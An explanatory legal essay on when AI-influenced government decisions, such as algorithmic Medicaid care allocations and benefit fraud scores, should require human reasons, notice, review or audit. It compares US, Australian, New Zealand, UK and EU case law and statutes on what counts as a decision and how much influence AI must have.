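# When AI-Influenced Decisions Should Require Human Reasons, Disclosure or Audit

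## Why some official decisions must be explained and others need not be

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers when they grant licences, pay benefits, levy taxes or enforce regulations. It requires officials to explain some of what they do, either to the person concerned or to the public, and lets them do much else without explanation. Courts and legislatures worked out that division for human officials and now have to apply it to AI-influenced decisions, meaning those that an AI system makes or that a person makes after using its output. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory and labelled 445 of them high-impact. These figures don't measure how many decisions AI influences, because one use may affect nobody in particular while another scores everyone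 in a benefits programme. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also do not have to report their uses.

A case from Arkansas illustrates most of the difficulties. Ethel Jacobs of West Helena was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and was fed through a tube. Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, paid aides to wash, dress and feed her while her son was at work. Nurses had always used their own judgement to set the number of hours. On 1 January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to software that sorted people into categories of need, and cut Jacobs's care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that represented her, said in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that 47% of people in the programme lost hours. State officials defended the new method as more objective than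 the nurses' discretion.

The department owed Jacobs an explanation because it had the power to set her hours, even though a nurse had filled in her assessment, a vendor had supplied the software, and Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, had invented the algorithms. After a three-day trial, the federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ordered the department to restore her hours until it gave her specific written reasons for the change. A letter stating that the assessment tool had produced the number 35 would have been accurate but would not have helped her. She needed to know which facts about her condition had affected the number, because those were the facts she would have to dispute.

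The department would have struggled to supply them. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas briefing named after the care programme, reports that the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it, and knew of nobody at the department who could. The briefing is by the same lawyers and gives one side's account of the testimony, but the trial gave it some support, because Fries himself went through Jacobs's file and found that the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have.

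### Cases and rules

An administrative decision is ordinarily an act by which a public body applies its legal powers to a particular person's situation, such as granting an applicant a permit or a patient 35 hours of care. In judicial review, a court examines whether such an act was lawful. The judge checks that the agency had the power it used, took the steps the law requires and reached a conclusion the evidence can support, but does not usually recalculate how many hours the patient needs. If the decision fails any of these checks, the judge normally sends it back to the agency. Marshall's order followed this pattern, since the department remained free to cut the hours once it had explained its decision.

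This restraint has a historical reason. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that as agencies became more technical, generalist judges lost the ability to check their work on the merits. The law came to rely instead on records, stated reasons and disclosure, which let a court test whether a decision was plausible without repeating the agency's analysis. If that is right, an agency that gives no reasons removes most of what a court could review.

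Not every official act triggers these duties, and the oldest dividing line in American law comes from two Denver tax disputes. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving a street. The charge depended on facts specific to each property, and the Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%, and the Court held that no owner had a constitutional right to be heard. It reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, it is impractical to give them all a direct voice in adopting it.

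This distinction rests on two ideas about what an individual can contribute. A landowner knows things about her own lot that the assessor may have wrong, so hearing her makes the result more accurate. She has no special knowledge of whether Denver as a whole is undervalued, and if she objects to a citywide increase, she can vote alongside the other taxpayers it affects. Later statutes commonly require agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and state the rule's basis, so rules come with reasons too, but the agency gives them once, to everybody. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), describes each procedure as making up for what the other lacks, with focused argument in individual cases and broad participation in rules.

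Jacobs's cut rested on both a finding that she belonged in a certain category and a policy, affecting thousands of people, that gave those in the category 35 hours. Her federal suit concerned what the department had to tell her. In 2018, a state judge stopped the use of the formula altogether because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018).

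### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons makes decision-makers more careful. An official who has to explain how a woman's condition justifies the number of hours she is allotted must look at both, and will catch some errors by doing so. Jacobs was placed in the wrong category, and nobody noticed until litigation forced someone to trace how her file had produced her score. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows how having to explain a decision can expose an error.

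Reasons also help a person challenge a decision. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) lists what constitutional due process gives Americans who receive benefits: notice, a chance to challenge the decision, a decision that is not arbitrary, and standards that a person can find out. Idaho's care programme for disabled people gave them a right of appeal without the other protections. From 2011, an assessor scored each person on a proprietary form and typed the scores into a "Budget Tool", which calculated a sum of money. Managers could raise the sum only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and nobody had defined that phrase. The state did not give people a copy of the form, so those who appealed had to guess what they were appealing against.

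A reviewing court needs the same information at a later stage, and it also needs to know which official or institution is responsible for the decision. Caputo usefully separates outsiders' ability to identify who is responsible from their ability to see the grounds of the decision. A perfectly clear printout of an algorithm would show only the grounds.

The remaining purpose is respect for the person. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research into procedural justice, which found that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, when the authority gives an explanation they can follow. They take the explanation as a sign that the authority was neutral, respected them and listened. Abiri concludes that an accurate system can still look arbitrary to the people under it. If this purpose rests on acceptance alone, it is probably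 the weakest of the four grounds for a legal duty, because a well-written letter can reconcile someone to a wrong result. A stronger basis is the moral claim that someone who holds power over another person's daily care should have to answer to her, whether or not the answer makes her feel better.

### Why process is rationed

All this takes time and money. Caputo gives the example of a revision to the US air quality standard for fine particles. It changed one number, but took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble, though the statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis. He uses the term "scrutability tax" for the accumulated delay, expense and defensive paperwork that agencies and the public bear.

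In individual cases, the burden takes the form of longer waits. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. If a proper written explanation took an official one hour, explaining the outcome to everyone in that queue would occupy about 65 full-time staff for a year. That expense would be small relative to the assessment contracts, which are worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars over five years. Hearings that took ten hours of staff time per person would occupy about 650 staff. These hours are only illustrative, but the difference helps explain why legal systems require reasons more readily than hearings.

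Too much process can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Citron cites *White v. Mathews* (1976), in which a federal court found that delays in disability benefit appeals had denied applicants due process. Legal systems therefore impose extra duties only on decisions that meet certain conditions, called thresholds. For constitutional due process, American courts follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh the person's interest and the risk of error against the burden of more procedure.

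### What automation changes

Citron's article was the first full account of how software affects this arrangement. Her central claim is that automated systems merge the individual case with the general rule and keep the safeguards of neither. This happens when programmers turn policy into code. American food stamp law, for instance, limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, subject to six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The harsher policy would then apply to everybody, although no official chose it and no one published it for comment, and to each recipient it would look like a finding about her own case.

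Her main evidence came from Colorado. The state's benefits system went live in September 2004 after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties, and it issued hundreds of thousands of wrong determinations, many of them because programmers had mistranslated the rules into code. The state's error rate on food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5%. Newspapers reported that the system was wrongly applying income limits to women with breast or cervical cancer, but the error still took two years to correct. People who received a wrong decision could not tell whether the mistake was in their information or in the system's version of the law, so they did not know whether to send in a payslip or find a lawyer.

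Citron chose these cases because they were conspicuous disasters, so they do not show that software generally errs more than clerks do. She suggests that milder distortions would stay hidden, which seems likely, but it also means that nobody has counted them. The Colorado record does show a difference in scale, because a miscoded rule produces errors across a whole state on the same day, while a clerk who misreads a rule gets only her own caseload wrong. Automation may also remove the staff who could have explained the result. Texas, for example, expected to lose 60% of its eligibility workers within two years.

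Sometimes no official knows the reasons for a decision, as in Arkansas. The algorithm there was a 16-page set of sorting rules, not a machine-learning system. People at the department could have learned it, but according to the lawyers, none had. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by trade secrecy, and Arkansas suggests a third cause, officials' ignorance of their own system. The problem is worse with systems that learn from data, because even the developer may have no rule to cite.

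Responsibility is divided in the same way. The Arkansas nurse who knew Jacobs did not know how the algorithm worked, and Fries, who did, did not know Jacobs until the trial. Having an official make the final decision does not necessarily bring this knowledge together. Citron notes that eligibility workers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, yet vast numbers of wrong ones still went through. She attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it.

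In Australia, by contrast, human assessors have no legal authority to replace the result of the scoring tool for home care, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The article covers an October 2026 report on the tool by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government. The health department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions and to the need to distribute limited funds consistently. The Ombudsman answered that those trials predated both the current tool and the current law. Nobody in the investigation checked the scores for clinical accuracy, so the Ombudsman's criticism concerns how the department runs the system, not how often it errs.

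### Four duties and three questions

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed many remedies, most of which fall under four heightened duties. Notice means telling people about a decision and the part AI played in it. Human-given reasons means that an official who answers for the decision states the grounds that actually produced it, as Marshall ordered for Jacobs. Human review means that a person reconsiders the case. It is meaningful only if that person has the information, training, time and authority to reach a different result, and the Australian assessors lack that authority.

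An audit examines the system across many decisions, so it can find faults that no individual letter would reveal. The judge in the Idaho case, a class action for more than 4,000 people, found that the state had built its Budget Tool on a small and unrepresentative set of data. Idaho knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but did not recalibrate it, and had no procedure for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. An official could have truthfully explained every step of one person's calculation and left all of these faults in place. This is presumably why Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, made two separate recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, published rules and a route to review, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the health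 department had complied with neither.

No agency can perform all four duties for everything it uses software to do, so there must be a threshold for when they apply. Three questions mostly determine whether a case meets that threshold, and the first is whether the agency has made a decision at all. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli asked legal experts from several countries about a hypothetical case. A restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid and reaches a page saying that she does not qualify. The page gives no reasons, and she can no longer correct her form. The experts disagreed about whether that page is a decision she can challenge in court.

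If there is a decision, lawyers next apply an influence test to settle how much the AI output shaped it. The Arkansas software fixed the hours of care. A tool that summarises a medical file for a doctor leaves the doctor to decide, though what it omits may matter a great deal. The last test is the stakes test, which measures how much the result matters to the person affected. Jacobs lost eleven hours of care a week, while a caller whom a voice bot sends to the wrong desk usually loses a few minutes. The Department of Veterans Affairs nevertheless lists its call-centre bot among its high-impact uses.

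## Finding the decision in a chain of automated steps

An AI tool in a government office usually flags a claim as suspicious, scores an applicant or moves a file down a queue days or weeks before an officer signs a letter. Courts generally treat the letter as the reviewable decision, meaning the act they will agree to examine, and leave the earlier steps alone. They formed this habit when clerks did the preparatory work. It made sense while an officer looked at the whole file at the end, because a mistake in an early memo would show up then and the person affected could challenge it. It works badly if the early step has already settled the outcome, or if the person gives up before any letter arrives.

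### Final action in American law

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge "final agency action", and the usual definition of "final" comes from the Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the Bureau of Reclamation, in a written opinion, that the Klamath irrigation project was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish, and had proposed minimum water levels for some of the reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts that used the water sued the Service. The Court held that the Service's opinion was final, even though the Bureau still had to decide how to run the project.

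It applied a two-part test, which the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 2016 in a dispute over wetlands. The action must "mark the consummation of the agency's decisionmaking process", which excludes tentative and intermediate steps. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. The Service had finished its own work, and its opinion changed the Bureau's legal position, because the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the Service's conditions. In the wetlands case, the Army Corps of Engineers had classified a piece of land as containing waters under federal control. The Court held that this classification was also final, even though the Corps had not ordered the owner to do anything. By contrast, in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court had refused to review the Commerce Secretary's census report to the President, because the President was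 free to order changes.

A step in the middle of a chain can therefore be final if the law binds whoever acts next. Assessors have no authority to replace the Australian home-care score, so it would probably be final under American law. A fraud score that an officer may lawfully ignore looks more like the census report, even if no officer ever ignores it.

American judges disagree about whether an agency document that has practical effects but no legal ones can count as a final action that courts may review. *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"* (Sheffner, 2018), a briefing for Congress, describes a case about telemarketers who mix recorded clips with live speech. Federal Trade Commission staff wrote that such calls fell under the robocall rules, and a trade group said that its members would have to lay people off. Two of the three judges held that the letter was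 not final, because it gave the views of staff who could not bind the Commission. Judge Millett dissented, arguing that courts must "look beyond the agency's say-so" to what a document does in practice. The same argument would arise over a score that an agency labels advisory, and the majority's approach would usually keep the score out of court. Sheffner points out that a broad definition of "final" would swamp the courts with challenges to half-finished work, while a narrow one would let agencies make important choices in informal documents that no judge could examine.

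The Act also bars review of matters "committed to agency discretion by law", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) put most refusals to enforce the law in this category. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Court presumed that such refusals are unreviewable. An agency deciding whether to act on a violation must weigh its budget and chances of success against other possible cases, which judges are badly placed to do. An agency that declines to act also generally uses no coercive power against anyone, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge.

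An agency that uses a model to rank complaints for inspection will refuse many of them, because inspectors never reach the ones at the bottom. *Heckler* probably shields most of those refusals, but its presumption against review gives way where a statute specifies when the agency must act. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), for example, the statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate certain complaints about union elections and sue if he found probable cause. *Heckler* also left open whether the presumption protects an agency that has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abandons its duties. A ranking model is closer to a general policy than one inspector's choice is, because it weighs every complaint the same way. A litigant would still have to show that the agency knew what the model was doing.

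Justice Marshall agreed with the result in *Heckler* but rejected the presumption. He noted that a separate part of the Act requires agencies to explain why they denied a written request, so the FDA may have owed the prisoners reasons even if no court could overturn its refusal. Legislatures can likewise require notice or reasons at a step in an AI-influenced decision, even if they exempt that step from court review.

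### The letter that nobody decided to send

Australian courts start from a similar rule. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the regulator had found companies controlled by the businessman Alan Bond unfit to hold broadcasting licences, partly because of Bond's own conduct. The High Court held that a reviewable decision is generally one that is "final or operative and determinative", at least in a practical sense. The finding about the companies was reviewable because the statute provided for it, but the findings about Bond himself were only steps in the reasoning.

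*Bond* settles which conclusions a court may review. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter sent without anyone having reached a conclusion. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, of which about 335,000 was interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer named Celantano discussed the request with both men and then typed some details into a template. The system produced a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner: "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day allowed.

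The tax office then told Pintarich he still owed the interest. Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain why it mentioned interest. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. He had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. In 2016, the office cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it and that the office could not decide the same question again.

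He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that his reading of the letter was the natural one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, explains that they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest, so there was no decision on the interest. The judges conceded that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less dependable, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

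Justice Kerr dissented. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's mistaken version without checking it, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. A court order likewise remains an order even when it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr would have examined whether an authorised officer was doing his ordinary work, and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately thought. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He did not expect such cases to stay rare, since departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions.

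Later criticism of the majority has centred on full automation. If a decision requires a human mental process, then a refusal issued entirely by software is not a decision, and the applicant has nothing to challenge. The same reasoning can hurt agencies, because an automated demand for money would have no legal force either. But the person who receives the demand is unlikely to know this and will often pay.

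The judgment is narrower than the criticism implies. The dispute was over whether the tax office had used its power to cancel interest, and the majority said cases on reviewability gave little help with that. It also accepted that its two elements of a decision might not suit every issue. Parliament can remove the problem by statute, as it did for business name registration, where the law treats a computer's decision as the agency's own. Without such a statute, a government lawyer can still cite *Pintarich* against someone whose claim no human considered.

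### Moving the decision upstream

New Zealand's courts have been more willing to review what a computer produces. Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his convictions, and its software replaced the date of each conviction with the date of the sentence. A High Court judge ruled that producing the report was "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical", so he had no power to review it. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges rejected that reasoning. The Ministry ran the system, and police and sentencing judges used its data every day. They said producing a report was an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review". The judges thought the real question was how far such review should go, which they left for another case.

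They did not need to say this to decide the appeal, which failed because the Ministry had already corrected the dates. The software was also an ordinary records system. Even so, when the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused him a further appeal in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), it described the court below as having found the reports open to challenge. The law firm Simpson Grierson predicts in *Automation under review* that future litigants will challenge the way agencies design, test and correct their systems more than they challenge individual outputs.

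A conviction report is a preparatory step that other people rely on when they decide on a sentence, a job or a firearms licence. The Ministry can correct an error at the source much more easily than Yorston could correct it in each of those decisions. This is a good reason to allow review of some preparatory steps, even where the law also lets people contest the final act.

European data protection law reached a similar position through a dispute about a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the law permits them. Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that the Regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, to human intervention, and to a chance to contest the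 result.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument (case C-634/21). The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

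The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the bureau, which did. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and legislatures elsewhere have worded the required degree of influence in several different ways.

In March 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, proposed a wider definition of a decision in draft guidance. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the definition would cover any outcome of consideration or analysis that "may either impact or influence actions taken or engage a person's right". A fraud flag would meet that definition, and so, arguably, would a place in a queue. The letter to Pintarich might also meet it, since the wording does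 not require a human to do the analysis. The definition can be this broad because the UK rules apply only to decisions that are also significant and solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved. Lawyers would then argue about whether a held-up payment affects someone significantly, rather than whether a flag is a decision.

### Flags, queues, non-selection and silence

A fraud flag usually leaves the outcome open. An American court applying *Bennett* would call it tentative and wait for the officer's finding. The claimant has a better argument if the flag stops a payment she already receives, because she then loses money solely because of the software. The agency would reply that the stop is provisional, but that reply becomes less convincing the longer the stop lasts. A European court following the SCHUFA judgment would also consider how closely officers follow the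 flag.

Queue order is harder to challenge because everyone in the queue may eventually get what they asked for, and courts give agencies wide latitude in how they use their staff. Some American courts have still treated inaction as final when the consequences were grave enough. Sheffner gives the example of an agency that failed to act on a petition to suspend the registration of pesticides containing DDT. A patient whom a model moves from the third week of a waiting list to the fifteenth could make a similar argument, but only if she found out that a model had moved her.

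The most useful precedent on non-selection is *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), decided by Western Australia's Court of Appeal. Two organisers applied to the Shire for permits to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The Shire granted one, and the court held that it had thereby refused the other, even if no official had considered the refusal. Justice Kerr relied on the case in *Pintarich*, but the majority distinguished it because its facts were unusual. The reasoning should extend to a model that shortlists applicants for a fixed number of grants or school places, because giving a grant or place to one applicant leaves fewer for the rest. It is of little use to a person whom a model never selects for an offer of help if the agency could have helped her without turning anyone else away.

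The law already has remedies for an agency's failure to respond. American law counts a "failure to act" as agency action, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, and courts can compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Judicial review in New Zealand also covers a failure to exercise a statutory power. These remedies work best for someone with a pending application that the agency has a duty to answer. The restaurant owner in Conticelli's hypothetical, who reached a web page saying she did not qualify, may not be in that position, because the agency could argue that it never received a complete application from her.

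### Three places to set the trigger

A legislature can trigger duties for AI-influenced decisions at the final act, at the step that in practice settles the result, or at any step that narrows a person's options. Under *Bennett* and *Bond*, the trigger would mostly be the final act, although both leave some room for an earlier conclusive step. Under the SCHUFA judgment, it would be the step that settles the result. The British draft definition comes close to covering every step that narrows a person's options.

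Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for a benefit. A model sends 1,500 of them to a fraud inquiry, and the agency pays the other 8,500 at once. Officers deny 300 of the claims under inquiry. Another 200 claimants give up during the delay, and the remaining 1,000 get their money late.

| Trigger | 300 denied | 200 who gave up | 1,000 paid late | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final act | Yes | No | No | 300 |
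| Step that settles the result | Yes | Only if the delay counts as settling their claims | No | 300 or 500 |
| Any step that narrows options | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,500 |

A trigger at the final act misses 200 of the 500 people who end up without the benefit. Some of those 200 may have been fraudsters who withdrew once someone began investigating. But if officers had denied the 200 at the same rate as the 1,300 claims they finished, about 23%, they would have denied 46 and paid 154. On that assumption, 154 people lost money they should have received, and the agency's count of refusals would not include them.

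If the duties are triggered at the step that settles the result, the number of people protected depends on how officers behave. Here officers paid more than three-quarters of the claims they finished, so the flag did not settle those claims and the denial still triggers the duties. A judge might also include the 200 claimants who gave up, reasoning that no official did anything further to decide their claims. If officers had denied 1,450 of the 1,500, the flag would have been the effective decision, and the duties would have covered everyone flagged. Claimants cannot see these rates, so this trigger would work only if agencies recorded and disclosed how often their officers depart from the model.

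On the day of the flag, nobody knows which 200 people will give up, so a duty meant to keep them from doing so has to reach all 1,500. A trigger at any narrowing step does this, but if a full explanation took an hour of staff time, the agency would spend 1,500 hours instead of the 300 needed with a trigger at the final act. Two-thirds of the explanations would go to people it was going to pay anyway. Ordinary software also narrows people's options at many minor points, such as when it rejects an address or routes a call. If people got a notice each time, most would stop reading them.

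The different duties may therefore need different triggers. A short notice that a claim is on hold, with an expected date and a person to contact, is cheap enough to send to everyone the model flags. Some of the 200 might also wait if they received one. The notice need not explain why the model flagged the claim, because the explanation could help a dishonest claimant change her story. Full reasons can wait until a claim is denied. The law could also treat any claim still on hold after, say, 60 days as refused, so that the claimant could demand reasons and appeal. This deadline would not help people who give up in the first few weeks, so the notice would have to go out as soon as the model flags the claim.

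## Measuring how much AI shaped the decision

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit, and her file is 80 pages long. One AI tool summarizes it in one page. Another gives her a risk score of 82 out of 100, meaning most past claimants with similar records turned out to be ineligible. A benefits officer reads the summary and the score, opens two of the original documents and denies the claim. The summary left out a specialist's letter on page 61 saying her condition had become much worse.

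The denial is plainly a decision in which AI played some part. Whether any heightened duties follow depends on the wording of the influence test, which varies widely between laws. Some of these laws bind only businesses and others only public bodies, so their wording is easiest to compare if we imagine that each one binds this officer's employer.

### From "entirely automated" to "materially influence"

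Britain's intelligence services have the narrowest test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the special rules on their automated decisions apply only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The officer had that opportunity, so the rules would not cover her denial even if she had always followed the scores.

Ordinary data protection law covers a little more. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", which, read literally, would exclude any decision that a person signed. The British Act rules out that reading. Its Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Britain's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, define "solely" as "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging that involvement must also consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by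 means of profiling". Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, as the risk score does. The score therefore weakens the agency's position but does not settle the matter. This officer looked at some of the evidence and had the power to pay, so a British court would probably find her involvement meaningful.

If the court disagreed, the agency might have broken the rules on solely automated decisions. Britain now allows most such decisions, provided the person can get information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because this decision uses health data, the agency would also need either the woman's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. In the EU, she could also argue under the SCHUFA judgment that the score was itself the decision if the officer drew strongly on it.

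The EU may yet amend Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewrite as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The explanatory text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), described solely automated decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". It added that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The rewrite would have kept the word "solely", so it would have changed when full automation is lawful but not the influence test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

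In February 2026, the Council's presidency deleted the proposed rewrite of Article 22 from the member states' draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's changes on personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions none to Article 22, which suggests but doesn't prove that the deletion survived. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament still had no position in late October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus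 talks*. Negotiations cannot start without one, so the existing Article 22 stays in force.

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that businesses use to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The word "substantially" seems to extend the test beyond full automation. But the law firm ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) points out that the regulations exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, so California's test is close to the British one. The regulations probably don't cover the officer's denial if she understood the score and weighed it against other evidence. She might struggle to show that she did, because she opened only two documents.

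American federal agencies have followed a different test since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued a memorandum on their use of AI. They must take extra precautions when an AI system's "output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" with legal or similarly significant effects. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the 2024 memorandum that this one replaced used the same phrase for AI that affects people's rights. A human's involvement does not exempt a decision, because the test concerns the grounds for the decision. The word "a" also allows for more than one principal basis. If the score was one of the officer's main grounds, the test covers her denial even though she thought about it carefully. The score's role is hard to prove, however, because she can write a letter that cites the two documents and never mentions the score, and the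 agency can then call the score a secondary consideration.

Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and sets a lower threshold. An AI output "materially influences" a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and affects the outcome. An output can do this by scoring, ranking or classifying people, by recommending a result or limiting the options, or by changing in some other meaningful way how someone decides. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

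The second condition can be read in two ways. The statute lists scoring as a way of affecting the outcome, so any score the officer used might qualify automatically. ZwillGen reads the condition more strictly. Colorado's earlier law, which never took effect, covered outputs "capable of altering" a decision, whereas the new one requires an actual effect. The statute has no general exclusion for human review, but ZwillGen thinks a company could still deny material influence if a person checked every output against the inputs and applied independent judgement. The woman's score probably meets the test on either reading, because the officer read it, had little other information and reached the result it pointed to.

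She could still lose because Colorado's law exempts "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". If the agency describes her score as a fraud score, the law may not cover it, however much the score influenced the decision. The law also applies to people "doing business in Colorado". It lists public benefits among the subjects it covers, but a court may have to decide whether a state benefits office does business there.

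The EU's AI Act regulates systems in place of individual decisions. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed;
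- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

One example of a narrow procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning unstructured data into structured data. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so none of the four conditions exempts the risk score.

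How carefully the officer worked does not matter either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system on the list stays high-risk even if a person takes part in each decision, LexBlog reports. That makes sense because the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, it would also remove the duty to provide oversight. The guidelines are still a draft, and the checks that the Act requires of organisations using such systems begin only on 2 December 2027, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

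The results of most of the other tests depend heavily on how the officer behaves. The table gives the likely results for three cases. In the first, she reads all 80 pages and would have denied the claim anyway. In the second, she weighs the score heavily alongside the summary and the two documents. In the third, she signs whatever decision the score implies.

| Influence test | Reads everything, would have denied anyway | Weighs the score heavily | Signs whatever the score implies |
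|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely automated (UK intelligence services) | No | No | No |
| Solely automated (GDPR, UK) | No | Probably not, though SCHUFA may help her in the EU | Yes |
| Replace or substantially replace (California) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Principal basis (US federal agencies) | No | Probably | Yes |
| Materially influence (Colorado) | Arguably not | Yes, unless it is a fraud score | Yes, unless it is a fraud score |
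| High-risk system (EU AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The woman cannot tell which of the three happened, because she would receive the same letter in each case. Under most of these laws, her rights depend on facts that only the officer knows.

### Tools that only summarise or draft

This analysis has focused mainly on the score, but the agency's mistake was in the summary. Colorado law largely exempts summarising tools through two definitions. Its definition of the technology leaves out a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" that a person will then review in administrative work. Its definition of a consequential decision leaves out the use of AI to summarise or present information, as long as the system produces no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference that materially influences" the result. Only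 the second exemption refers to influence, so a tool that only summarises can qualify for the first however strongly its summaries affect who gets paid.

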